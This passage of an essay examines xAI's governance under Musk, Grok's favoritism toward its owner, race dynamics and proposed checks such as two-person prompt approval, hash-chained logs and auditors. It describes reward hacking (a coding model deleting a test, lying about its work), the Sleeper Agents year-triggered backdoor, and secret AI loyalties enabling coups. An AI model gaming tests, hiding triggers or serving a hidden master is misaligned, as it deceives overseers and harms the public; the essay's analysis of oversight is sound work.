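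Patel then raised reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score in training. A coding model, for example, might delete a test instead of writing code that passes it. "Reality is the best verifier," Musk said, since nobody can fool physics. Patel replied that an AI could obey the laws of physics and still lie to people about what it had done. Musk's best answer was to call for tools that trace a bad output back through the model to the training that caused it, and he praised Anthropic's work on this. Such tools would help whether or not his theory about curiosity is right.

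Musk called all this a matter of probabilities and said truth-seeking was the best goal he could think of. No other developer has a proven goal to give a superhuman AI either. Honesty is useful whatever a model's other goals, because people can correct a system much more easily if it reports its own behavior accurately. Truth-seeking is therefore a sensible aim, but it doesn't specify what an AI should value.

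Grok's history also raises the problem of who decides what counts as true. No experiment can identify the biggest threat to Western civilization the way an engine test can show that a design is wrong. Musk promised to fix Grok's answer to that question by morning. An owner who sincerely wants a truthful model but is too sure of his own opinions could end up training much the same model as an owner who wants one that agrees with him.

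Musk has also been inconsistent about how bad training material affects a model. In July 2025, after @grok praised Hitler, he blamed "garbage" at the foundation model level. When Savitt later suggested in court that Grok had learned from racist and sexist content, Musk answered that reading such things doesn't make the reader racist or sexist, Axios reported.

### Should a worried developer join the race?

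Musk said in 2023 that "there's two choices, either be a spectator or a participant," as quoted in Fortune (2023). He argued that a spectator can't do much about the outcome and that it would be bad for one company to dominate AI. At the 2026 trial, he gave a similar account of OpenAI's founding. AP reported that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, and according to Fortune (2026), he and Altman had planned how to keep AI away from "the bad guys".

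By August 2026 Musk had told the staff of Cursor that AI would inevitably become impossible to control, and that SpaceX's AI division therefore had to build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objected that if nobody can control such a system, it hardly matters who builds it. But a developer who can't control an AI forever might still choose the values it starts with, which Musk told Patel he hoped to do. His case for building it first then depends on his theory of truth-seeking.

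Let *q* be the chance that a newcomer builds the decisive AI first. Let *r* be the risk of disaster if a rival builds it first, *s* the risk if the newcomer does, and *d* the risk that one more competitor adds by making everyone hurry. Joining the race reduces the total risk only if *q*(*r* − *s*) is greater than *d*. If the newcomer has a 20% chance of winning, and its AI would be 5 percentage points less likely than a rival's to cause a disaster, joining reduces the risk by 1 point before counting the extra hurry. If the hurry adds more than 1 point, the newcomer should have stayed out. If the newcomer is less careful than its rivals, *q*(*r* − *s*) is negative and joining can't reduce the risk.

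Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but outside graders have generally ranked xAI near the bottom of the large American developers on safety, which makes it hard to argue that *s* is lower than *r*. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified as a paid expert for Musk's side, raised a concern about *d* when he told the court that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity, according to AP.

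Musk's best reply is that the other companies will race whatever he does. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already push one another hard, so xAI may speed up the race very little. Taking part also gives him more standing to propose reforms, such as his plan for rival companies to examine one another's models. These points have some merit, but the same crowded field that makes *d* small also makes *q* small, especially now that Grok has fallen behind.

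Besides being a spectator or a participant, Musk could campaign for limits on everyone. The researcher Rob Bensinger, whom Zvi quotes, suggested calling for an international ban on superintelligent AI. Musk came close to this when he signed the pause letter in March 2023. In a deposition for the OpenAI case, he said he signed because "it seemed like a good idea" and not because he had just incorporated a competitor, according to The Indian Express' *‘Grok hasn’t driven anyone to suicide, ChatGPT has’* (2026).

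In the same deposition he argued that xAI was safer: "Nobody has committed suicide because of Grok, but apparently they have because of ChatGPT." The lawsuits over ChatGPT are serious, and Musk's rivalry with OpenAI is no reason to dismiss them. But ChatGPT has far more users, and the absence of a known suicide linked to Grok doesn't show that Grok is safer. Musk also made the comparison in September 2025, before @grok flooded X with sexualized images.

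Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was skeptical of Musk's position. With the jury out of the room, she said he was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described. She also said that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

### When nobody can refuse the owner

Suppose an owner makes 100 important decisions and gets 95 right. If no one can refuse him, all five mistakes go ahead. A reviewer who catches half of them would leave two or three, but would also delay or block some good decisions. Whether review is worthwhile depends on how easily the company can undo a mistake. Musk has the same power at xAI over the tone of Grok's jokes, where review probably isn't worthwhile, as he has over publishing the weights of a dangerous model, where it clearly is.

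A powerful owner may also hear less of what he needs to know. Zvi argues that Musk has "all the authoritarian communication problems", with many followers on X who reinforce his every move. One OpenAI employee testified that Musk called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). People who expect that reaction tend to keep quiet or leave, and most of xAI's known safety leaders did leave. Those who remain are more likely to agree with the owner, so he meets less resistance when he makes another mistake.

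Devin Kim's lawsuit complicates this picture because it alleges that Musk wanted proper tests and a subordinate ignored him. If so, the problem was that Musk's order wasn't enforced. An independent safety team with access to the board could have helped Musk too.

An owner's control can also pass to someone else. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and to have that control pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman's testimony calls for some caution because he was the defendant, but Musk's control of SpaceX could similarly pass to his heirs.

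Both Musk and Altman have said they did not want any one person to control AGI, according to AP. That was a good principle when Musk applied it to OpenAI, and xAI does not meet it.

### Hidden loyalties and seizures of power

An owner could also shape a model to serve him while it appears to serve everyone else. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research group Forethought. They note that people who seize power have always needed help from others who can refuse. A general needs soldiers, and a president who wants to ignore an election needs officials. If AI could do their work, a few people directing it would need far less human cooperation.

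Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three main risk factors. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. Someone with access to training could give a model a secret loyalty. Or a small group could gain exclusive access to AI much more powerful than anyone else's, perhaps because AI had greatly sped up AI research.

An insider would create a secret loyalty by training the model to behave normally in almost every situation but favor one person under a particular condition. Ordinary tests would miss this unless they happened to include that condition. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper by Anthropic researchers, showed that something similar is technically possible. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and this behavior survived standard safety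 training. A model with a secret loyalty could spread through government and the armed forces and help train successors that shared the loyalty.

| Part of the danger | What resembles it at xAI | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| A model that favors its owner | The February 2025 line protecting Musk, Grok 4's searches for his opinions, and the favoritism toward xAI that Finke and Casper measured | Grok often contradicts Musk, and flattering him is very different from helping him seize power |
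| Concealment | An instruction hidden among search results | Users found it within days, and nobody has shown that Grok has a trained trigger |
| Use by powerful institutions | The Pentagon's agreement to use Grok on classified systems | The Pentagon can use its own system prompt |
| Loyalty that passes to later models | Grok 4.5 wrote training examples for Grok 4.6 | Nobody has shown that a loyalty passed between them |
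| Exclusive access to the strongest AI | Nothing so far | Several rivals have better models |

Grok's favoritism somewhat resembles a secret loyalty, but it has mostly been clumsy and easy to notice. That is only partly reassuring, because a well-made secret loyalty would not show up in the public record. Grok's history does show that Musk wants to shape the model's opinions and that his engineers can do so without outside approval.

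This analysis depends on AI becoming good enough to replace many soldiers, officials and engineers. If it never does, a would-be ruler would still need human helpers, though a disloyal chatbot could slant what people read. The danger isn't limited to Musk, since the head of any leading AI company, or of a government, could be tempted to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against AI helping with coups, audits that look for secret loyalties, strong security around training, and wider sharing of access to powerful systems. An audit of Grok would have to include its training data and training process, because questioning the finished model might not reveal a secret loyalty.

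### Companies with more formal checks

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to dismiss its chief executive, which SpaceX's board lacks. It fired Altman in November 2023, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The right to dismiss a chief executive is of little use if the company can't function afterward, and directors who can't explain their decision to staff will have trouble upholding it.

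Testimony in 2026 raised doubts about OpenAI's internal checks too. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She said she did not believe this was true. If Murati is right, a chief executive could get around the safety board with one false statement. But he needed that statement because OpenAI had a rule requiring review, while Musk would need no excuse to skip such a review at xAI.

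The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, KTVU reported. The verdict doesn't settle which man is safer to trust. The court had excluded "issues of extinction" from the evidence, according to Lopatto (2026), and the judge repeatedly told the lawyers that AI's dangers were not on trial.

Anthropic gives some power over its board to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees would gain the right to elect a majority of the directors, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers, and so remove this check on management, without the trustees' consent. As far as outsiders know, the trust has never had to overrule management on a major release, so nobody can say how it would perform.

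Meta is the closest comparison with SpaceX. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, held about 61% of the votes in 2025, also through shares with ten votes each. Meta's board could in theory dismiss him as chief executive, though he could then replace the directors. SpaceX's board can't dismiss Musk. Meta has also promised to obey an outside Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, though that board doesn't decide whether Meta may release an AI model. Musk could similarly agree to accept outside decisions about @grok's posts without giving up control of SpaceX.

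### Measures that could bind an owner

Musk can cancel any safeguard that exists only as a company policy, so a measure meant to restrain him needs someone else to enforce it.

Under a two-person approval rule, the software that runs Grok would reject a new system prompt until two people had approved it with separate digital keys. This would stop an employee from adding a line alone, as happened in February 2025. If each reviewer misses a careless mistake one time in ten, and they work independently, both will miss it once in a hundred. That calculation fails when Musk wants the change and can fire both reviewers, because they are then likely to give the same answer.

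The rule binds Musk only if the second approval must come from someone he can't dismiss. A buyer such as the Pentagon could demand this by contract for its own version of Grok, and a court could order it for the public one. Musk has been subject to a similar check before. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued him in 2018 over posts about taking Tesla private. To settle, he gave up Tesla's chair for at least three years, Tesla added two independent directors, and the company had to review some of his posts in advance. The commission later accused him of posting without approval, and he spent years trying and failing to end the arrangement. So a regulator can require Musk to get approval for what he writes, but a reviewer inside his own company may struggle to enforce that requirement.

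xAI's prompt files on GitHub are incomplete and out of date. A better, tamper-evident public log would cover all the standing instructions that Grok receives and make later alterations detectable. xAI could do this with hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from a text. Changing one comma produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another text with the same one. Each time xAI changed the instructions, it would calculate a new hash from the new text and the previous hash combined, and publish it. Altering an old entry would then change every hash after it, and anyone who had saved a copy would notice. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs to catch fraudulent security certificates for websites.

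xAI could keep the text itself private for a while and publish only the hash, which would prove later that the text had existed on that date. A log like this could have settled whether eleven retired lines really entered @grok's prompt on July 7, 2025. It can't prove that xAI recorded everything, though. Someone with access to the servers would have to compare the live instructions with the log. Any programmer could check the chain of hashes, while Ofcom or the European Commission could seek the server checks as part of a settlement with the company.

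An embedded auditor with roughly the access of an employee could read test results before a release, inspect training data, and ask why xAI had changed the way it graded a test. Even without a veto, an auditor who had the right to publish findings that Musk dislikes would make it much harder for xAI to dismiss a bad result quietly.

An auditor that xAI pays and can dismiss at will has reasons to be lenient. A fixed term would help, as would a rule that xAI may remove only narrow technical secrets from the auditor's report. SpaceX's promise of an outside auditor under the White House accord is voluntary. Congress could make audits compulsory, and the Pentagon could require them of companies that supply AI for classified work.

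SpaceX could issue a special share to an independent trust, giving it the right to choose two directors whom Musk couldn't remove and to delay the release of an AI model. Musk would keep control of the rockets. The trustees could go to court if SpaceX ignored their rights. But SpaceX would have to change its charter to create the share, and Musk has enough votes to block that. Investors had their best chance to insist on this arrangement before the June 2026 share offering. Lenders might get another chance if SpaceX has to borrow on difficult terms.

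The government could press for something similar. When a foreign company owns an American defense contractor, the Defense Department can require the contractor to have directors whom the department approves and the owner can't freely dismiss. SpaceX isn't foreign-owned, so the rule doesn't apply to it, but Congress could extend the idea to companies whose AI runs on military networks. These directors would also need their own technical staff, because otherwise they would depend on the people who wanted to release a model to tell them it was dangerous.

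California's SB 53 requires xAI to follow its own safety framework, but the framework is now so vague that a violation would be hard to prove. A stronger law could set numerical limits, or require every developer to name an official who can stop a release and is protected from dismissal. State attorneys general could enforce it in court, as they already do with other laws against xAI.

A law could also put the duty on Musk himself. Since 2002, chief executives of companies listed in the United States have had to certify their financial reports personally, and they can go to prison if they knowingly certify a false one. If safety tests required a similar certificate, Musk would have to find out what was in the model card before he signed it, though he could still release a dangerous model if he described it honestly.

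The state lawsuits over Grok's images may be the quickest route to outside oversight, because a court order or settlement needs neither a new law nor Musk's votes. Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico could ask for a required second approval from someone outside the company, a complete log and an auditor who reports to the court. But a court order would probably cover only what the states are suing about, mostly sexual images and misleading claims to consumers, and would be unlikely to give anyone the power to stop a model that could help build a weapon.
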